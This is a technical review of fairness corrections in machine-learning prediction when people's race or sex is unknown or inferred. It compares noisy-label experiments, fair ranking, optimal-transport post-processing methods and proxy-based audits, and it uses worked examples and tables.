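When 70% to 80% of the group labels were correct, all six methods performed about equally well. The threshold optimizer performed best when more than 90% were correct, so it is the most sensitive to label accuracy.

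### The same corrections with real guesses

The researchers also tried real gender classifiers, which make more realistic errors than random changes do. They collected the Twitter posts of 736 American politicians and predicted each politician's party from the text. Three neural networks guessed gender from the posts, one of them using images as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for men and for women, ranged from 72% to 77%. All three were much better at recognising men, and the text-only network was right about 88% of the men and 57% of the women.

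Without correction, the fairness ratio was 0.52. The table shows the ratio after correction with gender guessed by the network that used images (balanced accuracy 76%) and with the politicians' true gender. The last column is the improvement with guessed gender as a share of the improvement with true gender.

| Method | Ratio with guessed gender | Ratio with true gender | Share of improvement kept |
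|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.69 | 0.90 | 46% |
| Reweighting | 0.72 | 0.91 | 51% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.67 | 0.84 | 47% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.68 | 0.86 | 47% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.73 | 0.89 | 57% |
| Threshold optimizer | 0.71 | 0.94 | 46% |

With guessed gender, each method kept about half of the fairness improvement it achieved with true gender. All six methods passed the 0.8 rule of thumb with true gender, but none did with any of the three sets of guesses. The predictions of party were about as accurate with guessed gender as with true gender, and within 2 percentage points of the uncorrected model in both cases.

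The researchers emphasise that correcting with guessed groups worked much better than not correcting, and they recommend using inferred groups if the classifier is at least 75% accurate. A developer who has to meet a fixed standard such as the 0.8 rule would be less optimistic about the same results. With a fifth of the politicians held back for testing, each ratio also depends on fewer than 150 people, so the differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

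They call the disparate impact remover the method least sensitive to label errors and suggest it for classifiers that are around 75% accurate. This may be poor advice, since the method loses relatively little with worse labels partly because it achieves the least with perfect ones. On the politicians, it had the lowest ratio of the six methods with both true gender and these guesses. Exponentiated gradient reduction also lost slightly less than it did.

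### Fourteen classifiers under random noise

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers at predicting public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. Sex was the protected attribute. They flipped each person's recorded sex with probabilities from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 points. They repeated each test ten times and measured fairness with the true labels.

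Their fairness measure averages the differences between women and men in true and false positive rates. It should be zero under equalised odds, but it can also be zero when the two differences cancel. For example, if qualified women are approved 10 percentage points more often than qualified men, and unqualified women 10 percentage points less often than unqualified men, the measure is zero even though both rates differ between women and men.

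Accuracy again hardly depended on the noise. Fairness depended more on the classifier and the dataset than on label quality, and most of the fairness methods stayed close to equal odds at every noise level. The most reliable methods included reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction, which both assume correct labels, and the private learning method of Mozannar and colleagues, which allows for noise. The two robust methods of Wang and colleagues, designed for noisy groups, were inaccurate on some or all datasets even without added noise.

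The worst results came from two methods that change a finished model's decisions according to the person's recorded sex. The reject option classifier, which changes borderline decisions to favour the disadvantaged group, was unfair on all four datasets at every noise level. Calibrated equalised odds, which changes some decisions at random, became fairer on some datasets and less fair on others as noise rose. Both were already among the least fair methods with perfect labels, so label errors cannot be the main reason for their poor results.

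Differences between the tests may explain why these findings seem to contradict the steady decline in the six-method comparison. A label flipped with a probability of 50% contains no information about sex, so a method that remains fair at that level cannot owe its fairness to the labels. On the law school and hospital data, even ordinary classifiers were close to equal odds, so there was little unfairness to correct. The ordinary classifiers also used recorded sex as a feature, while exponentiated gradient reduction did not use it when making predictions. Leaving sex out may have been enough to produce fair results on some of these tasks.

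Adversarially reweighted learning, one of the most reliable classifiers, does not use the protected attribute. It finds regions of the data where the model makes many mistakes and gives them more weight. On three of the four datasets, it was comparable to the methods that used sex. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a developer still needs true group data to check whether such a method works in a new setting, and to notice if it stops working later.

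### Rankings

Errors in the guessed group can do more visible damage in a ranking, where each person's place depends on everyone else's. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its recruiter search. It reorders candidates so that each group gets at least its share of the top places, however many places are counted. For example, if 30% of the candidates are women, the top ten must include at least three women and the top twenty at least six.

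To get realistic error rates, the researchers ran five existing classifiers on people whose race or gender was on record. Four used names and one used photographs. The classifiers tended to label minorities as White, and the photograph classifier often labelled women as men. The researchers then gave the ranking algorithm labels with these error rates, in simulations and in three case studies with real data.

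The resulting rankings were often much closer to the original unfair order than to the order the algorithm produced with true labels. In some cases, a group that had not been disadvantaged in the original ranking became disadvantaged after the correction. If a ranking guarantees places for women, a man mislabelled as a woman can take one, while a woman mislabelled as a man loses the benefit. The researchers advise against using inferred groups in fair ranking unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

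This advice is much stricter than the 75% threshold in the six-method comparison, but the two measure different things. The 75% recommendation compares correction using guessed groups with no correction at all, so a partial improvement counts as a success. The ranking study also looks at how each of several groups fares, and one group can be worse off even when the average improves.

### Wrong labels do more harm than missing ones

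The gradual decline in the six-method comparison does not appear in every study. *FairSplit* (2026) presents a training method for image classifiers and tests it on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The researchers either changed some of the group labels at random or deleted them, then measured the demographic parity gap. Without fairness correction, the classifier's gap was 52.8 percentage points.

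| Group labels | Parity gap |
|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 21.8 |
| 30% deleted | 28.0 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 |
| 50% wrong | 54.0 |

With 10% of the labels wrong, the method still removed almost half of the gap. With 30% wrong, it removed nothing. By the shift formula, a refitted correction would still keep 16% of its benefit with 30% wrong, so this method's benefit fell more steeply. Accuracy rose from 82.8% with 10% of the labels wrong to 85.5% with 30% wrong, as expected if the correction had stopped working.

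Deleting 30% of the labels did about as much harm as getting 10% of them wrong. A developer with an uncertain classifier might therefore do better to discard the doubtful guesses than to use them all. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023) propose this in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*. Their group classifier estimates how uncertain each guess is by repeating the prediction with different parts of the network switched off. They apply the fairness requirement only to people whose group it guesses with low uncertainty.

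In experiments on five datasets, enforcing fairness with everyone's guessed group reduced unfairness but lost more accuracy than using true groups. Applying the fairness requirement only to people whose group was guessed with confidence improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In most tests, the result was better than training with everyone's true group. A model trained only on people whose group was uncertain, with no fairness requirement, also tended to be fairer than one trained on everyone.

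They explain this by arguing that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group it cannot infer. This reasoning holds for people whose features don't help predict their group. These people are spread across the groups in the same proportions as the whole population, so their predictions add nothing to the difference between group averages.

When one group is much smaller than the other, an uncertain guess can still be informative. The Williams applicant had a 44.5% probability of being Black, so the guess was almost as uncertain as possible. But only 12.5% of adults in that example were Black, so the name and address were strong evidence about race. A rule that excludes uncertain guesses would exclude this applicant, even though people like this contribute to the gap. Kenfack and colleagues judge uncertainty by how stable the prediction is, which does not solve this problem.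 A developer could instead exclude people whose probability is close to the group's share of the population.

### Do random errors understate the harm?

Most of these experiments create bad labels by changing good ones at random, and some make the error rate higher for one group. In the six-method comparison, unequal error rates made almost no difference as long as the balanced accuracy stayed the same, and the paper concludes that the pattern of errors matters little. The shift formula suggests a narrower reading. In the substituted version, the remaining gap depends on the sum of the two groups' error rates, which doesn't change if balanced accuracy stays the same. In the refitted version, changing from 80% correct in both groups to 72% in one and 88% in the other reduces the remaining gap only from 64% to 63%. In all these simulations, the errors were still random within each group. The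 ranking study has the same limitation, since it applied realistic error rates to people chosen at random within each group.

If labels are changed at random so that 80% are correct at every combination of features, they still add information about the group that the features do not contain, whereas a guess made from the same features adds none. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the best fair predictor with such a guess is the same as with no label at all, while a label with independent information brings the problem closer to the case where the groups are known. Experiments with random changes therefore test an easier problem than most developers face.

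The test-score example lets us compare the two kinds of error directly. The classifier based on scores misclassified 25% of candidates, all from the stronger half of group +. Suppose the employer instead had labels that were wrong for a random 25% of each group and used the same substituted correction. Candidates from group + who scored below 0.5 and got the other group's map would rank below everyone in that group and so get the lowest corrected prediction, 0.25.

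| | Guesses from scores | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 25% | 25% |
| Difference in averages that remains | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| KS distance that remains | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Added squared error | 0.025 | 0.019 |

Real guesses and simulated random errors give the same difference in group averages, but the real guesses leave a larger KS distance and lose about 30% more accuracy. A developer who simulated random errors and looked only at group averages would miss both effects.

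Other experiments gave similar results, including one in which Awasthi and colleagues mislabelled only people whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares the two kinds of error in a related problem, where the proxy stands for a causal variable instead of the group. Adding independent noise to the proxy made the predictions only slightly less fair. When the proxy absorbed part of the biased features, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount absorbed, then levelled off. Meanwhile, the corrected predictions returned to their original values, so the correction seemed to improve when measured by closeness to the original model.

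Errors in guesses of race are more like the second kind, because they vary with neighbourhood and income. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* finds that these errors can shrink the measured gaps between groups even when the classifier's overall accuracy is high. A correction fitted to the shrunken gaps would be too weak.

Random errors can also overstate the harm. A real classifier could make most of its mistakes on people who would get nearly the same prediction from either group's map, so the wrong label would matter little. A developer can't tell this case from the harmful one by the proxy's average accuracy. To find out, the developer has to run the whole correction with the classifier's actual guesses on people whose true group is known, including enough members of the smaller groups to see who gets the wrong map.

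## Using the group probability instead of the guessed label

A label such as "White" doesn't show whether the group classifier gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. The soft plug-in keeps the probability, but it applies maps designed for people whose group is known. Methods designed for unknown groups start from an exact formula for the gap.

### A formula for the gap that needs no labels

With p₊ and p₋ again standing for the groups' shares of the population, the group signal is

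Δ(x) = P(S = + | x)/p₊ − P(S = − | x)/p₋.

It is positive if people with features x are over-represented in group +, negative if they are over-represented in group −, and zero if their group mix matches the population's.

Suppose a predictor f uses only the features. Group +'s average prediction is the average of f(X) over its members, which equals E[f(X) P(S = + | X)]/p₊, because people with identical features get the same prediction whatever their group. The same holds for group −, and subtracting gives

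E[f(X) | S = +] − E[f(X) | S = −] = E[f(X)Δ(X)].

In the test-score example, a quarter of candidates score below 0.5, where Δ is 2, and the rest score above it, where Δ is −2/3. The uncorrected averages in the two ranges are 0.25 and 0.75, so the formula gives 0.25 × 2 × 0.25 − 0.75 × 2/3 × 0.75 = −0.25, which is the true gap. The formula also gives the correct value for the hard plug-in, −0.094.

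The same derivation works with any bounded function h(f(X)) in place of f(X), so demographic parity holds exactly when E[h(f(X))Δ(X)] = 0 for every such h. If h is 1 for predictions of at most t and 0 otherwise, this expectation is the difference between the groups' cumulative distributions at t. Equivalently, parity requires the signals Δ(X) of people who share a prediction to average zero.

Exact group probabilities, unlike guessed labels, are therefore enough to check and enforce parity without knowing anyone's group. A label can even give a signal in the wrong direction. The most probable label for the Williams applicant is White, but dividing each probability by that group's share of adults gives a signal for Black against everyone else of 0.445/0.125 − 0.555/0.875 = 2.9, which is strongly towards Black.

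### The most accurate fair predictor

Divol and Gaucher used the group signal to turn the search for the best fair predictor into a matching problem. The signals average zero over the population, so the positive and negative signals have the same total size. Parity means that people with positive signals have the same distribution of predictions as people with negative signals, when each person is weighted by the size of their signal. A correction can achieve this by matching weight on one side with equal weight on the other and giving both the same prediction.

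Someone with a weak signal carries little weight, so one unit of weight represents many such people. At signal d it represents 1/|d| people, and moving it from an uncorrected prediction h to a new prediction y adds (h − y)²/|d| to the squared error. For a pair with predictions h₁ and h₂ and signals d₁ and d₂, the cheapest shared prediction is

y = (|d₂|h₁ + |d₁|h₂)/(|d₁| + |d₂|),

and it costs (h₁ − h₂)²/(|d₁| + |d₂|). Each person moves in proportion to the size of their own signal, and people whose signal is zero keep their uncorrected prediction. The best fair predictor comes from the matching with the lowest total cost, a problem known as optimal transport. It is two-dimensional here because each person has both a prediction and a signal.

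Divol and Gaucher proved that this gives a unique best predictor, provided that people with the same signal are not concentrated at single uncorrected values. When groups are known, the signal takes only two values and the solution is the familiar matching by rank. Otherwise, the matching usually has no explicit formula and must be computed numerically.

The test-score example can be solved by hand. The signal has one value for everyone below 0.5 and another for everyone above it, so the matching that adds the least squared error pairs a score of x with a score of x + 0.5. Both get the prediction (2/3 × x + 2 × (x + 0.5))/(8/3) = x + 0.375. The predictor is therefore x + 0.375 below 0.5 and x − 0.125 above it, the same as the refitted plug-in, and it adds 0.25 × 0.375² + 0.75 × 0.125² = 0.047 to the squared error.

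The refitted plug-in gave a different answer in the example where the correction overshoots, because the people labelled − had two signals. The transport method uses the difference between those signals.

| Score x | Signal | Refitted plug-in | Best fair predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.375 | 2 | x + 0.3 | 0.833x + 0.25 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 2 | x + 0.3 | 1.75x |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −2 | x − 0.2 | 1.25x − 0.375 |
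| 0.75 to 1 | −2/3 | x − 0.2 | 0.875x |

The matching that adds the least error pairs the first row with the third and the second with the fourth. In each true group, 60% of candidates then have predictions spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.5625, and 40% have predictions spread evenly between 0.656 and 0.875. Parity is therefore exact, and the added error is 0.043. The refitted plug-in added 0.060 and still left a KS distance of 0.2, so in this example the employer would get more accurate and fairer predictions by using the probabilities.

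### Computing the correction from data

FAUST, the method of Generali Lince and colleagues, estimates this predictor from a sample. The developer first trains an ordinary prediction model and a group classifier, then follows these steps:

1. Calculate the uncorrected prediction and the group signal of everyone in a fitting sample.
2. Separate people with positive signals from people with negative ones, and rescale the weights so that both sides have the same total. Anyone whose signal is almost exactly zero keeps their uncorrected prediction.
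3. Calculate the cost of matching each person on one side with each person on the other, and find the cheapest overall matching.
4. Give each person a target, which is the average of the shared predictions from their matches, weighted by how much of their weight went to each match.
5. Train a final model to predict the target from the uncorrected prediction and the signal, and apply it to new people. In the experiments this was a random forest, an average of many decision trees.

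The fitting sample need not include outcomes, but the group classifier must be trained on data with true group labels and should use the same features as the prediction model.

A developer who wants only a partial correction can choose a penalty λ on the squared Wasserstein gap. Each matched pair moves a fraction λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)/(1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)) of the way to its shared prediction. In the test-score example, λ = 0.375 moves everyone halfway. When groups are known, this fraction is the same for everyone, as Chzhen and Schreuder found. When groups are unknown, the fraction can vary, and it is larger for pairs with stronger signals.

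The matching step becomes slow for large samples. The whole procedure took under two minutes for 20,000 people but about 45 minutes for 50,000. For 200,000, the researchers solved the problem on random batches and averaged the results, which took from a fraction of a second to about 17 minutes, depending on batch size. FAUST handles only two groups, and the researchers have not proved how close it comes to the best predictor with a given amount of data.

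FairReg does come with such guarantees. Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, restrict predictions to a grid of evenly spaced values. This turns parity into a finite set of conditions, one for each grid value. The algorithm satisfies them by minimising a smooth convex function, sampling one person at a time. The fitting data need not include outcomes or true groups, as long as the developer has accurate estimates of the uncorrected model and the group probabilities. The drawback is that FairReg picks each prediction from the grid partly at random, so two applicants with identical features can get different scores.

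### Yes-or-no decisions and equalised odds

For yes-or-no decisions, the best rule that satisfies parity has a simple form. Divol and Gaucher show that it accepts a person if

η(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x),

where y is the cut-off the lender would use without a correction and κ is the number that makes the groups' acceptance rates equal. Rearranged, each person's threshold is P(S = + | x)t₊ + P(S = − | x)t₋, an average of two group thresholds weighted by the group probabilities.

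This resembles a soft plug-in but uses different thresholds. At a cut-off of 0.625 in the test-score example, an employer that knew the groups would use thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. Without the groups, t₊ must be 0.25 and t₋ must be 1. Candidates below 0.5 face a threshold of 0.25, and those above 0.5 face 1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.75. The employer accepts half of each true group, which the hard plug-in failed to do.

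The same rule appears as a special case in the work of Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. Their algorithm, LinearPost, allows any number of possible answers and groups, and the groups may overlap. For each answer y, it estimates the probability r(x, y) that the answer would be wrong, and for each group k it estimates the probability g(x, k) that the person belongs to it. It then chooses the answer with the lowest value of

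r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k)w(y, k).

The weights w shift the algorithm toward an answer for people likely to belong to a group that gets it too rarely. A linear program finds them, using only the features of a sample of people. The algorithm also adds a tiny random number to each r(x, y) to break ties.

LinearPost extends to equalised odds by treating each combination of group and outcome as a group of its own. In lending, the gap in true positive rates is

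E[f(X) × (P(+, repays | X)/P(+, repays) − P(−, repays | X)/P(−, repays))].

This avoids the error that the weighted estimator can make with equalised odds. But the lender needs the joint probability of group and repayment, so it needs data on some past borrowers for whom it knows both, which many lenders do not have.

When groups are known, a lender can always calculate the best fair score once and choose the cut-off later. Divol and Gaucher proved that this can fail when groups are unknown, because the best fair rule at a strict cut-off may accept people whom the best fair rule at a looser one rejects, and no single score can reproduce both decisions. In their example, people with uncorrected predictions between 0 and 1 and a strong signal towards one group are accepted at a cut-off of 0 but rejected at −3.

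### When the probabilities are wrong

All these methods replace the true signal Δ with an estimate Δ̂. The developer then misjudges the gap in averages by E[f(X)(Δ(X) − Δ̂(X))], which is at most

max|f| × E|Δ(X) − Δ̂(X)|.

If the developer knows the groups' shares, an error in someone's group probability changes their signal by the error divided by p₊p₋. Suppose the probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average and f is a chance of approval between 0 and 1. The largest possible mistake is then 20 points if the groups are the same size, but 56 points if one group is a tenth of the population. These limits halve, to 10 and 28 points, if the estimated probabilities average to the correct group shares, because a constant added to every prediction then cancels out.

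Xian and Zhao prove a similar limit for LinearPost. If the developer allows a gap of α between the groups, the true gap is at most α + ε, where

ε = maxₖ E|ĝ(X, k)/E[ĝ(X, k)] − g(X, k)/E[g(X, k)]|,

and ĝ is the estimated group probability. With two groups of equal size, correct overall shares and an average error of 5 points, ε is 10 points. A developer aiming for a gap of 5 would get one of at most 15.

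Their limit on lost accuracy is much less useful. It allows the error rate to exceed that of the best fair classifier by up to 2 × min(1 − α, ε/(α + ε)), which is 133 percentage points here, even though an error rate cannot rise by more than 100 points.

Both limits assume the errors are distributed in the most harmful way. In the formula for the misjudged gap, errors unrelated to the predictions cancel out. Individual probabilities can therefore be wrong without affecting fairness, as long as they are right on average among people with the same uncorrected prediction and the same estimated signal. For this reason, Xian and Zhao include an optional step that calibrates the group classifier.

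Ordinary calibration is too weak a condition. Suppose the classifier in the test-score example still gives everyone who scores above 0.5 a one-third probability of belonging to group +, but the true probability is now one-half for scores between 0.5 and 0.75 and one-sixth above 0.75. The classifier is still calibrated, because a third of these people do belong to group +. But after the correction, group + averages 0.0625 less than group −. The employer would find the error by checking the probabilities separately for each range of scores.

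Generali Lince and colleagues tested FAUST on the three public datasets by adding random noise to its inputs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Adding noise to the group probabilities increased the Wasserstein gap towards its uncorrected size but hardly changed the squared error. Adding it to the uncorrected predictions raised the squared error, while the gap stayed near zero. They conclude that the method is robust because both increases were gradual.

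A standard deviation of 0.5 is a lot of noise for a probability, so it is encouraging that fairness declined only gradually. But the noise was independent of the features, and real errors often depend on them. As with the plug-in, a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the decline.

Too little training data is a more realistic source of error. On the crime data, which has 128 features, FAUST did badly with 100 communities but about as well with 500 as with the full dataset. With small samples of the Law School data, pushing for full parity increased the error without narrowing the gap. This problem had disappeared by 10,000 students.

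### Proxies trained for later use

Sometimes one organisation has the true group labels and another trains the prediction model. Diana and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2022). The first organisation trains a proxy for the group and passes it to the second, which uses it to make its own model fair.

The proxy has to be multiaccurate, but it does not have to identify anyone's group accurately. A proxy is multiaccurate if its errors average zero when weighted by the predictions of any model the second organisation might choose from a stated class. In the notation above, E[f(X)(Δ(X) − Δ̂(X))] = 0 for every f in that class. The gap measured with the proxy then equals the true gap for each of these models. Diana and colleagues show that developers can often meet this requirement even when the features predict the group poorly.

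A change to the miscalibrated example shows why. The proxy there was off by one-sixth for everyone above 0.5. Suppose a second proxy is off by the same amount for these people, but too high for those born in even months and too low for those born in odd months. If birth month is unrelated to score and group, the second proxy, unlike the first, gives the exact gap for every model that uses only the test score.

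The guarantee covers only the stated class. A model that also used birth month could fall outside it, and so could a correction such as FAUST, which takes the proxy as an input. The organisation that trains the proxy therefore has to know roughly how the other organisation will use it.

Bharti and colleagues, who derived the worst-case limit for equalised odds, applied proxies to another kind of fairness in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025). They study whether a model's predictions are too high or too low on average for each group, rather than whether groups get equal predictions. Replacing the true group with a guess changes the measured average error by at most the square root of the product of the guess's error rate and the model's mean squared error. If the guesses are wrong for 10% of people and the mean squared error is 0.04, the limit is 0.063. A developer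 can lower the limit by improving either the guesses or the predictions, so better predictions partly make up for poor guesses.

### What a small sample of true groups adds

Many organisations could learn the true group of a few hundred people, for example through a voluntary survey. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) combines such a sample with group probabilities for everyone else. These probabilities can come from names and addresses that the prediction model does not use.

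It uses two estimates of the gap, the weighted estimate and the slope of a regression of predictions on group probabilities. The weighted estimate is too low if, among people with the same group probability, members of race A get higher predictions than those of race B. The regression estimate is too high if, within each race, people with a higher probability of belonging to race A get higher predictions. If both conditions hold on average, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

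When the lender favours race A by 10 points in each neighbourhood, the weighted estimate is 21.6 points and the regression estimate is 135. The true gap of 30 lies between the two estimates. When the lender instead favours race B by 10 points, the first condition fails. The estimates are 18.4 and 115, and the true gap of 10 lies outside that range.

The researchers use the small sample to check whether the conditions hold. In tests on voter data, their ranges for the true gap were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. They also impose the conditions while training a model, so that limiting the higher estimate also limits the true gap. The lending example suggests that the range can still be very wide, especially when the neighbourhood strongly affects the decision.

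Knowing some candidates' true groups can also reveal a faulty classifier. In the miscalibrated test-score example, the employer believes it has closed the gap, but predictions for group + are still 0.0625 lower on average. If the employer learned the true groups of 200 randomly chosen candidates from each group and compared the groups' average predictions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.014, so it would almost certainly notice the gap.

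### Acting on an inferred group

A correction based on group probabilities still treats people differently according to what their features suggest about their race or sex. Replacing the label with a probability does not remove the legal obstacle to using predicted race in American lending decisions. A developer could avoid calculating a group probability for new applicants by training an ordinary model to reproduce the corrected predictions directly from the features, but the predictions would be the same.

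Defenders can reply that this follows from parity, not from the method. Divol and Gaucher's theorem applies to the most accurate fair predictor however it is found, so a method that never calculates group probabilities will still produce predictions that depend on them if it works well enough. Calculating them openly at least lets an auditor see how much they affect each person.

Divol and Gaucher credit Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) with the objection about features unrelated to the outcome. In their simulated hiring data, hair length differs between men and women but has no effect on how well people work. A model that has to equalise hiring rates without sex as an input starts to use hair length.

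The threshold rule shows how this happens. Suppose two groups are the same size, the cut-off is 0.5 and parity requires κ = −0.05. Long-haired candidates have an 80% probability of being women and short-haired candidates have a 30% probability. With women as group +, long-haired candidates have a signal of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.44, while short-haired candidates have a signal of −0.8 and a threshold of 0.54. The correction is meant to help women, but it favours candidates whose data suggest they are women. It therefore rejects a short-haired woman with a prediction of 0.5 and accepts a long-haired man with the same prediction.

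A developer could leave hair length out of both models. That removes this particular injustice but not the general problem, since relevant features such as work experience also carry information about sex.

### Reversed order within a group

Divol and Gaucher proved that if the uncorrected predictions are unfair and no one's features reveal their group with certainty, every fair predictor must reverse the order of some pairs of people in the same group or give them the same prediction.

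To see why, suppose a fair predictor did keep the order. A given corrected prediction would then correspond to the same rank in both groups, because corrected predictions have the same distribution in each. It would also correspond to the same uncorrected prediction in both, because people with identical features get identical predictions whatever their group. The uncorrected predictions would therefore match at every rank, so they would already be fair.

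The reversals can be large. In the overshooting example, the best fair predictor gives a prediction of 0.86 to a member of group + who scored 0.49 but 0.70 to another member who scored 0.8, which would be hard to justify to the second candidate. Lipton and colleagues take such results as a reason to let models use the true attribute, since models can then satisfy parity and keep the order within each group, but this is an option only where the law allows it and the data exist.

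### When the features say little about the group

Closing a small gap can be very expensive if the features hardly reveal the group. The formula for the gap gives a lower limit on the cost. To bring the difference in averages to zero, a predictor has to change E[f(X)Δ(X)] by the whole original gap, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then implies

added squared error ≥ (original gap)²/E[Δ(X)²].

The denominator measures how well the features predict the group. It ranges from zero, if they are uninformative, to 1/(p₊p₋), if they determine the group. In the test-score example it is 4/3, so the limit is 0.0625/(4/3) = 0.047, which is exactly the amount the best fair predictor adds.

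The hard plug-in added 0.025 to the error to narrow that gap by 0.156, compared with 0.008 when the groups are known. By the same reasoning, any method that doesn't know the groups must add at least 0.156²/(4/3) = 0.018, which is a fairer comparison. Most of the plug-in's disadvantage therefore came from not knowing the groups.

In the artificial dataset of Generali Lince and colleagues, the outcome is 2X₁ − X₂ plus noise, and γ sets how strongly X₁ reveals the group. This increase in error can be very large there. Predicting −X₂ alone satisfies parity and adds exactly 4 to the squared error, so the best fair predictor adds at most 4. The table compares this with the increase when the group is known.

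| γ | Original gap in averages | E[Δ²] | Added error, group known | Added error, group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 3.9 to 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.77 | 3.24 | 3.4 to 4.0 |

At γ = 0.1, enforcing parity reduces predictive performance about a hundred times as much when the group is unknown as when it is known. The correction has to discard all the information X₁ contains about the outcome to remove the little it contains about the group. FAUST's predictions moved even closer to a constant at low γ, probably because estimates of such weak signals are mostly noise.

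Closing only half the gap at γ = 0.1 would still add at least 1 to the squared error, which is too much when the uncorrected model's error is only 0.25. Asking people for their group would help much more. If their answers were wrong at random 20% of the time, E[Δ²] would rise to at least 1.44, and closing the gap in averages would add about 0.11 instead of 4.
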